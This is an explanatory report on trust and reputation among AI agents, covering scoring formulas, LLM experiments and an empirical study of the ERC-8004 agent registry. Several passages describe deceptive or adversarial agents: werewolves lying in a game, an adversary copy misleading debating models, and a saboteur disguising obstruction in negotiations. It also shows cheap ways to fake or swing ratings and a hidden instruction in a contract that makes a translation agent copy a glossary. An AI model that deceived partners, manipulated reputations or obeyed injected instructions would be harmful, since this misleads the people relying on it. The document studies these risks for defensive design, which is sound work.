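Here t(k) is the list of scores after k rounds, and C is the table of shares, with one row for each peer giving an opinion. Multiplying by Cᵀ adds up the shares that each peer receives, weighted by the scores of the peers that gave them. A peer thus scores highly if high-scoring peers have had good experiences with it. The list p divides a total of 1 among a few peers that the designers trust in advance, and the constant a sets how strongly these peers influence the result. The update repeats until the scores settle.

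EigenTrust needs the peers trusted in advance to stop peers that rate only each other from keeping their scores. Suppose two peers give good ratings only to each other, nobody else rates them, and both start with a score of 0.1. If a is 0, both scores stay at 0.1. If a is 0.2, each peer loses a fifth of its score every round and has about 0.001 left after twenty rounds. In simulations, EigenTrust greatly reduced the number of fake files that peers downloaded, even when malicious peers worked together. The designers of a file-sharing network can put its founders on the list p. An open system of agents with different owners has no obvious equivalent of founders, and whoever wrote the list would have considerable power over everyone's scores.

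An EigenTrust score is also hard to interpret on its own. All the scores add up to 1, so an agent's score falls as the network grows, and a score of 0.01 doesn't mean that one job in a hundred succeeds. Because EigenTrust replaces negative results with zero, a peer that sent three fakes looks the same as one that nobody has tried, whereas subjective logic distinguishes the two.

### Is trust transitive?

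EigenTrust and witness discounting both assume that trust is at least partly transitive. If the purchasing agent trusts a witness and the witness trusts a translator, the purchasing agent has some reason to trust the translator.

A purchasing agent can rely on a witness's report about a provider if the two agents would usually agree about that provider's work. Suppose they have both judged the same 100 jobs and agreed on 95, and the witness approves of 90% of a certain translator's work. If they also agree on 95% of this translator's jobs, the purchasing agent would approve of between 85% and 95% of them, so the witness's approval rate is a fairly good guide. But perhaps only five of the 100 jobs were translations, and the other 95 were deliveries of office supplies. The two agents could then have disagreed about all five translations and still have agreed on 95 jobs.

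Trust in a witness extends to the agent it recommends only if the witness has been a good judge of the same kind of work. Jøsang therefore separates trust in an agent to do a job from trust in it to recommend others. A restaurant's agent may translate menus well but have no basis for recommending a legal translator.

The discounting rule makes long chains weak. Suppose a report of eight good jobs and two bad passes through three witnesses to the purchasing agent, and each recipient has a belief of 0.667 in the agent that passed it on. After these four links, the belief falls to 0.132 and the uncertainty rises to 0.835. This caution comes from the formula, not from measurements of how fast reports become unreliable.

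In experiments with chains of language models, *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that one model's influence spreads along the chain but fades as it goes. Influence here measures whether later models changed their answers, and they may have been wrong to change them.

### What the counts leave out

All these models assume that future jobs will resemble past ones. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that each agent has a fixed type, treats all its partners alike and doesn't respond to incentives. Ramchurn and colleagues describe a simulated market by Wu and Sun in which sellers did respond to incentives. The sellers learned to exploit buyers that always cooperated. When the buyers switched to tit-for-tat, which copies the other side's previous move, the sellers learned to cooperate because it was now more profitable. A seller's record from either period would have been a poor guide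 to how it acted in the other.

The jobs must also be comparable. If the trustor keeps a single count of good and bad outcomes, it treats a one-page letter and a forty-page contract as equal evidence. Separate counts for each kind of job are more relevant, but each covers fewer jobs, so the uncertainty rises again.

The trustor must also be able to tell good outcomes from bad ones. If the purchasing agent's checks catch only half of all bad translations, a record of eight good and two bad probably includes two undetected failures among the eight successes, and the estimate should be about 0.58 instead of 0.75. For confidentiality, a buyer that can't detect leaks would record ten successes after ten jobs and calculate a reliability of 0.92, no matter how many of the contracts the firm had sold.

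Other agents' approval can't replace judging the outcome. Chard and colleagues had a language model rate three comments by each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The ratings had almost no correlation (0.03) with the upvotes the agents had received. A second model's ratings largely matched the first's, though both models may be biased in the same way.

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone instead treat trust as a set of beliefs about why the other agent will succeed. The trustor believes that the trustee is competent and willing to do the task, and relies on the trustee as part of a plan. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026) describes their socio-cognitive account and Marsh's computational one as the two dominant perspectives on trust between agents.

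Suppose one of the translation agent's two failures was a Portuguese letter that it lacked the vocabulary for, and the other was a job it rushed because a richer customer was waiting. The beta estimate counts two failures. The socio-cognitive account attributes the first to a lack of competence and the second to a lack of willingness, so it predicts that the agent will probably fail on Portuguese again however much the company pays, but that a higher fee might prevent another rushed job.

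Ramchurn and colleagues note that socio-cognitive models assume knowledge of other agents' motives, which a dishonest operator in an open system will hide. Singh (2011), in *Trust as Dependence*, also objects that agents often rely on each other without anything as definite as a plan, particularly when they act on referrals. Singh instead represents trust as a conditional expectation, such as "if I pay, the merchant will deliver". A count of outcomes omits the condition but doesn't require knowledge of motives. A purchasing agent could sensibly use the count for routine work and consider motives when a job gives the translator a new reason to cheat.

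### Language models as judges of other agents

A purchasing agent built on a language model can read the evidence and form an opinion in words instead of using any of these formulas. Reid and colleagues cite two experiments as evidence that such agents have trouble recognising hostile partners.

In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had language models play 100 games of a version of the party game Werewolf. Two of the eight players are werewolves, who secretly eliminate another player each night. By day, all survivors debate and vote on whom to expel. The werewolves won 70 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 had no winner. Players also judged whether each statement was deceptive, and the paper reports an accuracy of 52%.

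These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Reid and colleagues add that the game is roughly balanced for competent human players, but no humans played in this experiment. The speakers labelled which of their own statements were deceptive, and even ordinary villagers gave that label to 107 of their 150 statements, often only because the statement was cautious. About 72% of the judgements were about statements with that label, so a player that called everything deceptive would have judged more accurately than the real players. Agarwal and colleagues don't name the model, and they give the number of statements as 7,320 in one place and 324 in another. The most useful result is probably that the players learned something from experience, though too slowly to win. Their suspicion of the werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% over the rounds, while their suspicion of the villagers stayed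 near 45%.

*When collaboration fails*, by Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, describes the other experiment, a debate study. According to Reid and colleagues, a single persuasive adversary lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points and moved more than 30% of the group towards a false answer.

The earlier *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested such an attack on three copies of a model. The copies answered a question, then read each other's answers and revised their own over three rounds before a majority vote. One copy was given a wrong answer and told to convince the others. With GPT-3.5, the group's accuracy fell by 20 to 30 points between the first and last rounds, depending on the subject. With GPT-4o, the change ranged from a 6-point fall to a 9-point rise, and the other copies agreed with the adversary less often by the end. Both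 models are now old, but the gap between them suggests that susceptibility depends heavily on the model.

Debate can lead models to wrong answers even when none of them is adversarial. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* found that models often abandoned correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning, and that accuracy could fall even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, Grok-4.20 was among the least accurate of the three models, yet it changed its own verdict in only 1.3% of cases and persuaded Qwen-VL to change 324 times. *Disagreements in Reasoning* found that models that reason at length before answering are harder to persuade, but also more persuasive when they share that reasoning. A buyer's agent should therefore be wary of judging a translator by how well it argues for its translation.

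Models do much better when they have a record to judge from. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models saw the history of four peers and had to pick the most reliable. On one set of questions, most models were right over 90% of the time. On a harder set, leading models stayed above 85%, while two small models scored 40% to 52.5%. Random guessing would score 25%.

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested this in negotiations where five agents bargained over a project and a deal needed four votes. One agent was a saboteur that secretly wanted no deal and disguised its obstruction as plausible objections. The same five agents played twenty games and carried only a trust score for each partner from one game to the next. Some agents chose their own criteria for the scores, and some followed a fixed list. Others only counted good and bad behaviour,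 and the beta formula turned the counts into scores.

By the fifth game, the agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments. The best method depended on the model. In the main set of games, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with its own criteria (about 98%) and Grok 4.1 Fast with the fixed list (95.5% to 97.4%). The beta formula came second for both and never fell below 89%, so it is a safe choice for a designer who doesn't know which method suits a model.

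Knowing the saboteur didn't by itself lead to more deals. In games with one hard bargainer among the honest agents, Grok's agents reached a deal 45.5% of the time without trust scores and 35.5% with beta scores. When Sarker and colleagues also told the agents how to use the scores in proposals and votes, the rate rose to 68.5%. With random scores and the same instructions, it was 55.5%, so the instructions helped most when the scores were informative. Gemini's agents identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok's but gained less from it. Both models' agents formed good enough beliefs but didn't use them well.

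Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, found much the same in 324 invented scenarios where the best choice can be calculated exactly. In each scenario, seven models each made three decisions in a row about whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice all three times in 96.9% of scenarios, and the other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

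The weaker models usually reacted to evidence in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In one scenario, the evidence justified an ordinary contract after a partner succeeded and a contract that tied pay to performance after a partner failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure.

Some models also passed up chances to learn. In another scenario, an agent could reserve the routes that two advisers recommended, or follow one adviser alone. Reserving both had a slightly lower expected cost at first, 1.837 instead of 1.860. But if the job succeeded, the agent couldn't tell which adviser had been right. Following one adviser revealed whether that adviser was reliable, and lowered the expected cost over all three stages from 9.282 to 8.681. In 15 scenarios of this kind, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the more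 informative option every time, Sonnet 5 chose it once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never chose it.

Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would have calculated from the evidence. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones, so each made only one fewer mistake overall.

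## How reputations are manipulated: the evidence from a public agent registry

In Sarker and colleagues' games, the saboteur could influence its trust scores only through its own behaviour, because the other agents scored what they had seen. In a public reputation system, it could also have written reviews. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru's *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* judges such a system by how accurately its scores predict the quality of future dealings. An attacker who makes the scores inaccurate can cheat and still look like a safe partner, or make an honest rival look like a bad one.

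### Six attacks on a score

Suppose honest customers have reported eight good jobs and two bad ones by the translation agent, so its beta estimate is 0.75. If the firm then engages in self-promotion by reporting forty invented good jobs, the estimate rises to 49/52, or 0.94. The uncertainty in subjective logic also falls from 0.167 to 0.038, so buyers become more confident in a less accurate estimate.

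Bad-mouthing uses false reports to lower another agent's reputation. If a competitor reports twenty bad jobs that never happened, the estimate falls to 9/32, or 0.28. Hoffman and colleagues note that a system that counts only positive reports is immune to this, but its honest users cannot warn others about agents that promote themselves.

In ballot-stuffing, a reviewer submits far more reports about an agent than it has had dealings with that agent. A restaurant that bought one menu translation might praise it fifty times in return for a discount. Allowing only customers to post reviews wouldn't prevent this, because the restaurant is a real customer, but a limit of one report per job would.

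An agent can exploit its reputation without false reports by alternating good and bad service. The firm could translate 40 menus well and then sell the prices in one valuable contract. Even if the victim reports it, the estimate falls only from 41/42 to 41/43 (0.98 to 0.95). Designers can make each failure lower the estimate more and for longer, but Hoffman and colleagues point out that this makes it harder for new agents, and agents with past failures, to gain acceptance. Some of those agents will be honest ones that had a bad network connection for a while.

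Whitewashing removes an agent's bad record entirely. After two good jobs and eighteen bad ones, the translation agent has an estimate of 3/22, or 0.14. If it returns under a new name, its estimate resets to 0.5.

The identities used in these manipulations come from a Sybil attack, in which one party creates many identities. A firm with fifty identities can review itself fifty times without breaking a limit of one review per customer, and it can switch to a new name whenever it needs one. Most of the research on defences therefore concerns how hard identities are to obtain and how to count reports from unknown identities when computing a score.

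### What cheap identities cost

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated how much a community loses when its members can change their names for free. In each round of their model, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. The players then meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Everybody can see the full history of every name, but nobody can tell a newcomer from an old player with a new name.

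If names were permanent, the players could cooperate with everyone except those who had broken this rule in the previous round. This rule fails when new names are free, because a player can defect, collect the payoff of 2, and return as a newcomer. The players could instead agree that everyone will defect forever after a single defection. That would work if no player ever made a mistake, but one typing error would end all cooperation.

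Friedman and Resnick's solution is that newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with any veteran it meets, and the veteran defects against it with probability q. How large q must be follows from comparing the gain from cheating with the cost of starting again. (This version assumes a large population and very few mistakes.)

1. A veteran that defects against another veteran gets 2 instead of 1, so it gains 1.
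2. If it then changes its name, it will meet a veteran in the next round with probability 1 − α. With probability q, that veteran defects, and the cheat gets −1 instead of 1.
3. If it had kept its old name, it would have met a newcomer with probability α, and with probability q it would have taken 2 instead of 1.
4. Starting again therefore costs q[2(1 − α) + α], or q(2 − α). The player is still in the game to pay this with probability 1 − α.

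Cheating stops being worthwhile when (1 − α)(2 − α)q is at least 1, where α is the share of players replaced each round. If a tenth are replaced, q has to be about 0.58. Whenever a veteran exploits a newcomer, the two get a total of 1 instead of 2, and the average loss per player is α/(2 − α) per round. That is about 5% of what full cooperation would give if a tenth of the players are replaced each round, and about 14% if a quarter are. Names that are easy to replace therefore cause a larger loss in a market where agents come and go quickly.

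Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does substantially better in a large population where mistakes sometimes happen. A veteran has to expect a better future than a newcomer, or it has no reason to protect its name. The least wasteful way to arrange this is for veterans to receive what newcomers lose. By this reasoning, the translation firm should charge its first customers less, as new sellers on eBay may have to, because the customers gain what the firm gives up. If buyers instead offered it only trivial jobs, the firm would lose business without anyone else benefiting.

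Some of the distrust that keeps good newcomers from getting work therefore helps to keep everyone else behaving well. An entry fee can do this instead, but it affects rich and poor players differently. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a tenth of the players leave each round, and money matters a hundred times less to wealthy players than to poor ones. A wealthy player gains 1 by cheating, so only a fee of more than 100 would deter it. A poor player can expect at most about 10 over its whole time in the game, so it wouldn't join at that fee.

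Friedman and Resnick's other alternative is to give each person only one identifier per community. An intermediary checks who is asking and signs the identifier without seeing it, so other players know that the holder has only one, but not who the holder is. Nobody can come back as a newcomer, so the community needn't treat newcomers worse than established members. For software agents, the intermediary would have to count operators instead of people, and setting up a second company is much easier than posing as a second person.

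### Which scores can resist fake identities

A community can also leave identities easy to create and choose a formula that ignores the fake ones. In 2005, Cheng and Friedman established which kinds of formula could do this. Traupman summarises their negative result as showing that any system with symmetric reputations is vulnerable in theory to Sybil attacks. A reputation is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of reports, so relabelling the agents doesn't change it.

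Suppose a market has a hundred agents and an attacker creates a hundred fakes, which rate each other exactly as the real agents rate each other. One of the attacker's fakes is now in the same position as the market's best-rated agent, so a symmetric formula has to give both the same score.

Some asymmetric formulas resist manipulation by fake agents because they measure reputation from the position of one particular agent, and the fakes can copy every report except that agent's own. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) discusses a formula based on maximum flow, which treats each agent's good experience with another as a pipe of a certain width. Suppose the purchasing agent has a pipe of width 10 to a restaurant's agent, which has a pipe of width 4 to the translation agent. At most 4 can flow from the purchasing agent to the translation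 agent, so the translation agent's score is 4. If the translation firm creates fifty fakes, anything that reaches them must first pass through the translation agent, so none of them can score more than 4.

But all fifty fakes can score 4. Stannat and colleagues add up the scores of an attacker's identities and compare the total with what the attacker earned by honest work. Under maximum flow, the total grows without limit as the attacker adds fakes, although no single fake scores higher than the original. If each fake's score is high enough to get it hired once, the firm can cheat fifty customers after doing one honest job for the restaurant.

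EigenTrust's list of peers trusted in advance also creates asymmetry. Maximum flow needs no common list because each buyer calculates scores starting from itself, but two buyers may then see different scores for the same agent. A newcomer scores 0 if no one connected to the buyer has hired it.

In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) compares the study of reputation systems to cryptography before it had a formal theory, and offers a system with a proved guarantee. Christiano observes that many working systems protect themselves by keeping their algorithms secret or avoiding high stakes. A reputation system on a public blockchain cannot rely on secrecy, because anyone can read its rules and records.

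### ERC-8004 and its three registries

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single party can rewrite it. ERC-8004 is a draft standard for putting AI agents' identities and reputations on blockchains. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed it for agents that have to choose partners outside their own organisation, and it has three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and points to a file that describes the agent and its services.
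- The reputation registry records clients' ratings.
- The validation registry is for independent checks, such as a repeat of the job by a validator that has staked money, or a report from attested hardware.

In De Rossi and colleagues' draft of August 2025, an agent that accepted a job also authorised the client to rate it. The version that went live in January 2026 lets any account except those of the agent's owner and operators rate it. The earlier rule would have kept strangers from bad-mouthing an agent, but it would not have prevented self-promotion, because a dishonest agent could have chosen its reviewers.

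Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and reputation record on three blockchains from the launch until 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
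| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score across 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% never pointed to a file. Across the registry, 49,187 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain, share the same description of a trading agent "with on-chain reputation". A purchasing agent picking Ethereum entries at random would have to check about 33 to find one with a valid file and a declared service. Xiong and colleagues counted declared services, so some of those may not work.

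Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that a score must meet before a buyer can use it as a sign of trustworthiness. The ratings behind the score must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few hostile ratings must not move the score far. Each rating must reflect a real interaction that others can verify. Manipulating the score must cost more than a manipulator can earn from it. They conclude that the reputation registry, as deployed, meets none of these conditions.

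### Mixed scales

Reviewers attach a free-form tag to each rating to say what it measures. Some ratings are marks out of 100, some are 1 or 0 for yes or no, and 732 on Base are an agent's revenue. This flexibility is deliberate, and a buyer can ask for only the ratings with a particular tag. But reviewers use even the same tag differently. The 19 ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum range from 3 to 100 and have a median of 4, apparently because some reviewers gave marks out of 5 and others out of 100. If one customer gave an agent 4 out of 5 and another gave it 86 out of 100, its average would be 45, although both customers were pleased.

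### Moving an average

The registry's own summary function returns the mean of the selected ratings. It accepts numbers up to 10³⁸, positive or negative, so one rating is enough to move any agent's mean to any value. Suppose an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, and an attacker wants the mean to be t. The attacker submits

(n + 1)t − nm.

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce its mean to 0.

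A registry could refuse ratings outside the range from 0 to 100. An attacker would then need several top ratings, and k of them give a mean of (nm + 100k)/(n + k). Setting this equal to t and solving for k gives

k = n(t − m)/(100 − t).

If the translation agent has ten ratings that average 80, raising the average to 90 takes 10 × 10/10 = 10 more ratings of 100. On Base, those would cost less than three cents. Reaching 99 would take 190 ratings and cost about fifty cents. Most rated agents have so few ratings that a single rating of 100 is enough to lift the median agent past 90, so the table lists the price of one rating as the cost.

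Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with a median, or with a mean that leaves out the most extreme ratings. A small number of hostile ratings affects the median much less than the mean, because an absurdly low rating shifts the median no more than an ordinary bad one does. If the translation agent's ten ratings are all 80, adding four ratings of 0 lowers the mean to 57 but leaves the median at 80.

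When there are many fake ratings, the median can be worse than a capped mean. If ten honest customers each rate an agent 80, ten fake ratings of 100 raise both measures to 90. An eleventh fake barely moves the mean but raises the median to 100, because the fakes are now in the majority. Posting all eleven on Base costs about three cents.

The median also hides failures. An agent with six jobs rated 100 and four rated 0 has a mean of 60 but a median of 100, so an agent could cheat on four jobs in ten without losing its perfect score. A buyer that wants to know how often an agent fails needs the counts of good and bad jobs, with some limit on whose reports are included.

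### Ratings without evidence

Reviewers can link a rating to a file that names a payment or a task, but the standard doesn't require this and almost nobody does it. Some reviewers may have done real business without documenting it, so Xiong and colleagues also searched Base for transfers of the digital dollar USDC in the form used by x402, a payment protocol for software agents. Only 6.2% of the reviewers had ever made such a transfer, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings.

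Xiong and colleagues call this a conservative test, since a reviewer passes by paying anyone at all. But the test counts only x402 payments, so a customer that paid by invoice, used a free service, or paid and reviewed from separate accounts would fail it. The result shows that outsiders can't verify most of the ratings, which violates the third condition, but not that most of the ratings are false.

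Xiong and colleagues also use past payments to compare costs and gains. On Base, the median agent with attributable payments had received $0.70, 259 times the cost of one rating. They excluded payments they couldn't assign to a single agent, so the real sums are probably larger. With gains that far above the cost of a rating, attackers would probably find it worthwhile to buy a reputation even for very small jobs, and a fake rating doesn't cost more when the jobs are more valuable.

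### Who counts as a Sybil

The flagged reviewers are the study's most striking result but also its least certain. Every new blockchain account needs some money to pay transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first money to its source and grouped reviewers with the same source. They excluded smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) as sources because many unrelated people use the same contract.

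Many unrelated people also use the same exchange. When customers withdraw cryptocurrency, the exchange typically sends it from one of its own accounts, which are often ordinary accounts and not contracts. If two strangers first fund their accounts from the same exchange account, the method would put them in one group. Xiong and colleagues don't mention excluding exchanges. A platform that gives every new user a little starting money could cause the same mistake. But if the method excluded exchanges, an attacker could escape detection by funding each fake account with a separate withdrawal.

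The payment records give another reason for doubt. On Base, 770 ratings claim proof of payment, 713 of them from flagged reviewers. Xiong and colleagues comment that reviewers can put anything in that field, but they also report that 669 of the ratings cite a payment number for an actual transfer. At least 612 of the flagged ratings must therefore cite real payments. Perhaps operators were hiring their own agents, or reviewers copied numbers from other people's transactions. Some of these reviewers may also be honest customers whom the method flagged by mistake.

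The flagged ratings raised some scores and lowered others. Among agents that also had other ratings, they raised the median agent's score by 11.0 points on Ethereum, but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. On Ethereum, the effect was largest for agents with a valid file and a declared service, at 15.9 points. Xiong and colleagues suggest that attackers were promoting the agents that buyers are most likely to choose. Alternatively, working agents may attract real customers, who rate them highly and happen to use the same exchange.

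Some groups of reviewers are very hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through the same contract. Each account gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction afterward. The shared-source rule skips contracts, so it wouldn't have flagged these accounts by itself. Xiong and colleagues found the operator by tracing the funding transactions further. On Ethereum, nine linked reviewers wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 88.9% of those ratings were 100.

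A group of 20 linked accounts on BNB Smart Chain wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all the ratings there, and gave a score of 70 in 73.2% of them. The group looks like an automated rating service, and whoever ran it may not have been trying to deceive anyone. Even so, a buyer shouldn't count its accounts as 20 independent opinions.

The percentages of flagged reviewers are therefore best read as the share whose independence is in doubt. It would help to know how many flagged reviewers remain after excluding known exchange accounts. The findings about mixed scales, missing evidence and low costs don't depend on the flags.

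### What the standard asked of buyers

Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the standard warns against unfiltered averages because Sybils can distort them. The summary function requires the caller to supply a list of reviewers to include. The attack with one enormous rating therefore fails against a purchasing agent that counts only reviewers it already has reason to believe. The standard's designers expected other services to help buyers draw up these lists by rating the reviewers, but those services hadn't emerged by the time of the study. Until they do, a company new to the market has no basis for choosing among 3,073 unfamiliar reviewers on Base.

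The validation registry was not in use on any of the three blockchains either, so the study couldn't test the stronger evidence that registry is meant to hold. The ratings are meant for low-stakes choices, and the validation registry for higher-stakes work such as translating a confidential contract. The study also covers only the first fifteen weeks of a new market, and Xiong and colleagues didn't examine whether anyone lost money by relying on a manipulated score. The study provides strong evidence that buyers shouldn't treat the raw ratings as a sign of trustworthiness, but much weaker evidence about what a finished version of the system could do.

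### Repairs and their cost to newcomers

Xiong and colleagues propose six changes but haven't built or tested them. Two would place very little burden on honest newcomers. First, the registry could hide agents that fail a standard test of whether they are active. A new translation firm would pass as soon as its file and service work. Second, the registry could fix a unit and a range for every tag and create one standard tag for an overall rating. Some developers have already done part of this. For example, a modified version called Nuwa restricts ratings to between 0 and 100, but only its own users benefit.

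A more robust way of combining ratings makes it harder for newcomers to build a reputation. Besides using the median, Xiong and colleagues want to limit how much each reviewer can contribute, having found one that rated the same agent 1,181 times. They also want scores to carry more weight when they come from more reviewers with evidence. A new firm that had done fifty good jobs for one loyal customer would then look almost as untested as a firm that had done one job.

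Requiring evidence of a payment or task would remove nearly all the current ratings. It would also disqualify ratings for free trial jobs, which are an obvious way for an unknown translator to start. A dishonest firm could still pay its own agent and get the money back, less any fees. Nearly all the payments that reviewers cite on Base went through one escrow service, which holds the money until the job is done and deducts fees before paying the provider. If those fees came to 5% of a $1 job, a fake rating would cost five cents, about eighteen times as much as now but still cheap if the next customer brings a valuable contract.

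Xiong and colleagues would therefore make it more expensive to influence a reputation when more depends on it. A reviewer might have to put up a deposit that it loses if somebody successfully disputes the rating, or its rating might count in proportion to what it has paid. An honest customer has little reason to risk money to praise a translator it has used once, so new agents would probably receive the fewest ratings. Weighting by payments would favour agents with large customers, which newcomers rarely have.

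The last proposal is to limit influence per person or organisation instead of per account. The registry would group accounts by their source of money or by a verified identity, and cap what each group can contribute. If it used the source of money, the mistake about exchanges would affect the market as well as research. For example, ten honest customers of a new translation firm might count as one because they all use the same exchange.

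*AgentValve* (2026), a scheme for authorising payments in open agent markets, builds on Xiong and colleagues' findings. It relies on the capacity that honest agents extend to a whole region of the network, not on identifying fake accounts. An attacker can create any number of identities inside its region and have them vouch for each other without increasing that capacity. This addresses the weakness that Stannat and colleagues found in maximum flow, where fifty fakes could each reuse the same score. A genuine newcomer also starts with no capacity and has to wait until an established agent risks extending some to it.

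Verified identities would spare newcomers most of these burdens. With Friedman and Resnick's once-only identifiers, each operator would rate others and be rated under a single identity, and clients could tell that a new translation firm was really new. But somebody would have to check every operator before issuing an identifier, and ERC-8004's designers wanted a registry that anyone could join without permission.

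## Deciding whether to rely on another agent

After eight good jobs and two bad ones, the purchasing agent estimated a 0.75 probability that the translation agent would do the next job well. The decision to send it the supply contract also depends on what the company would gain from a good translation and lose from a bad one. A restaurant with the same evidence could therefore sensibly hire the translator even though the company declines.

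Some philosophers tie the act of relying on someone more closely to the belief that they will succeed. Pettit (2004) uses both "trust" and "reliance" mainly for actions, and doesn't count an act as reliance if the person thinks the other party will probably fail. But a company with a deadline and only one available translator may have to hire that translator even if it thinks they will probably fail. It helps to calculate whether hiring them is worthwhile separately from estimating how likely they are to succeed.

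### The reliance threshold

Let p be the probability that the trustee performs, G the trustor's gain if it does, and L the trustor's loss if it doesn't. Relying then brings an average of

pG − (1 − p)L,

which is positive when p(G + L) is greater than L, or

p > L/(G + L).

James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, takes an equivalent rule from the sociologist Coleman's work of 1990.

Suppose a good translation is worth $10,000 to the company and a bad one costs it $90,000. The threshold is 90/(10 + 90), or 0.9, so a belief of 0.75 is too weak, and hiring the translator would lose the company $15,000 on average. If the company could recover $80,000 of the loss, the threshold would fall to 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. The same belief would then be strong enough, and hiring the translator would gain the company $5,000 on average.

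The company has to measure gains and losses against what it would otherwise do. If a familiar human translator would bring a certain gain of 5, the unknown agent offers only 5 more and puts 95 at risk, which raises the threshold to 0.95. If declining would cost the company 20 because the supplier's offer expires tonight, relying on the agent gains 30 and risks 70. The threshold then falls to 0.7, and the company should hire a translator it would otherwise avoid. An agent's long list of customers may therefore show only that they had no alternative.

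James also describes a version by Snijders and Keren that replaces money with utility, a measure of how much each outcome matters to the trustor. A loss that would bankrupt the company matters more than nine times as much as a gain one ninth its size, so the company's threshold would be above 0.9.

*Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) objects to reducing trust to a single number. The threshold rule doesn't refute this objection, because it can be used with any estimate of p, however that estimate was made. The objection matters more when the company tries to improve its chance of success, because a fine can make a translator more willing but not more competent. The estimate of 0.75 may also be too high for a contract full of prices if the ten small jobs gave the translator nothing worth stealing.

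### Reducing the loss

The company can often change the terms of the deal more easily than it can learn more about the translator. The table shows how several arrangements would change the company's threshold.

| Arrangement | Gain if the job goes well | Average loss if it goes badly | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| The firm certainly repays 80 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
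| The firm repays 80 with a probability of one half | 10 | 50 | 0.83 |
| An insurer pays 80, for a premium of 4 | 6 | 14 | 0.70 |
| The company removes the prices first | 8 | 20 | 0.71 |
| A human checks the translation for a fee of 3 | 7 | 12 | 0.63 |

Compensation lowers L only to the extent that the firm is likely to pay it. If there is an even chance that the firm disappears or refuses, the threshold is 0.83 and the company should still decline. A promise of compensation therefore lets the company rely on the firm with less confidence in the translation, provided it is confident enough that the firm will stay solvent and that the courts would make it pay.

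Insurance also lowers L, though the premium comes out of the gain. An insurer that shared the company's estimate of a 25% failure rate would have to charge at least 20 for covering 80. The company would then lose 10 even if the translation was perfect, so the deal would be worthless at any level of belief. A premium of 4 makes sense only if the insurer expects about one failure in twenty, perhaps because it has covered the firm for years. Such an offer is also evidence about the translator, from a party that loses money if it is wrong. (A company that fears bankruptcy might pay more than the average loss, as people do when they insure their houses.)

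Limiting an agent's access limits the loss it can cause. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would restrict less trusted agents to transactions below a certain value. In sensitive fields, an agent would have access only while it works on its task, and if it subcontracted part of the work, it could pass on only the permissions needed for that part. The company could apply the same idea by replacing the prices with blanks. The translation would be a little less useful because someone would have to put the prices back, but the translator couldn't leak them.

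A limit works whatever the agent's motives are, so it protects even against an honest agent that someone has hijacked. Hu and Rong point out that designers have to know which resources are dangerous and be able to restrict them. An attacker may also trick an agent into misusing a permission it legitimately holds, which is known as the confused deputy problem. For example, if the translation agent is allowed to query the company's glossary, a hidden instruction in the contract could make it copy the entire glossary.

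The last row of the table assumes that the human checker catches 90% of bad translations and that the company discards those, losing only the fee. But checking a translation can't detect or undo a price leak, so the company would also need to limit access to its prices.

### Stakes

A stake works mainly through p, by giving the trustee's operator a reason to perform. Suppose the translation firm could sell the contract prices for g, keeps that money even if somebody catches it, and loses a deposit S with probability q. Cheating brings it g − qS on average, so the deposit deters it when

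qS > g.

With a gain of 50 and a one in four chance of detection, the deposit S must exceed 200. If the firm also lost the proceeds of the sale when detected, S would only have to exceed 150, because the firm would weigh a 75% chance of keeping 50 against a 25% chance of losing its deposit.

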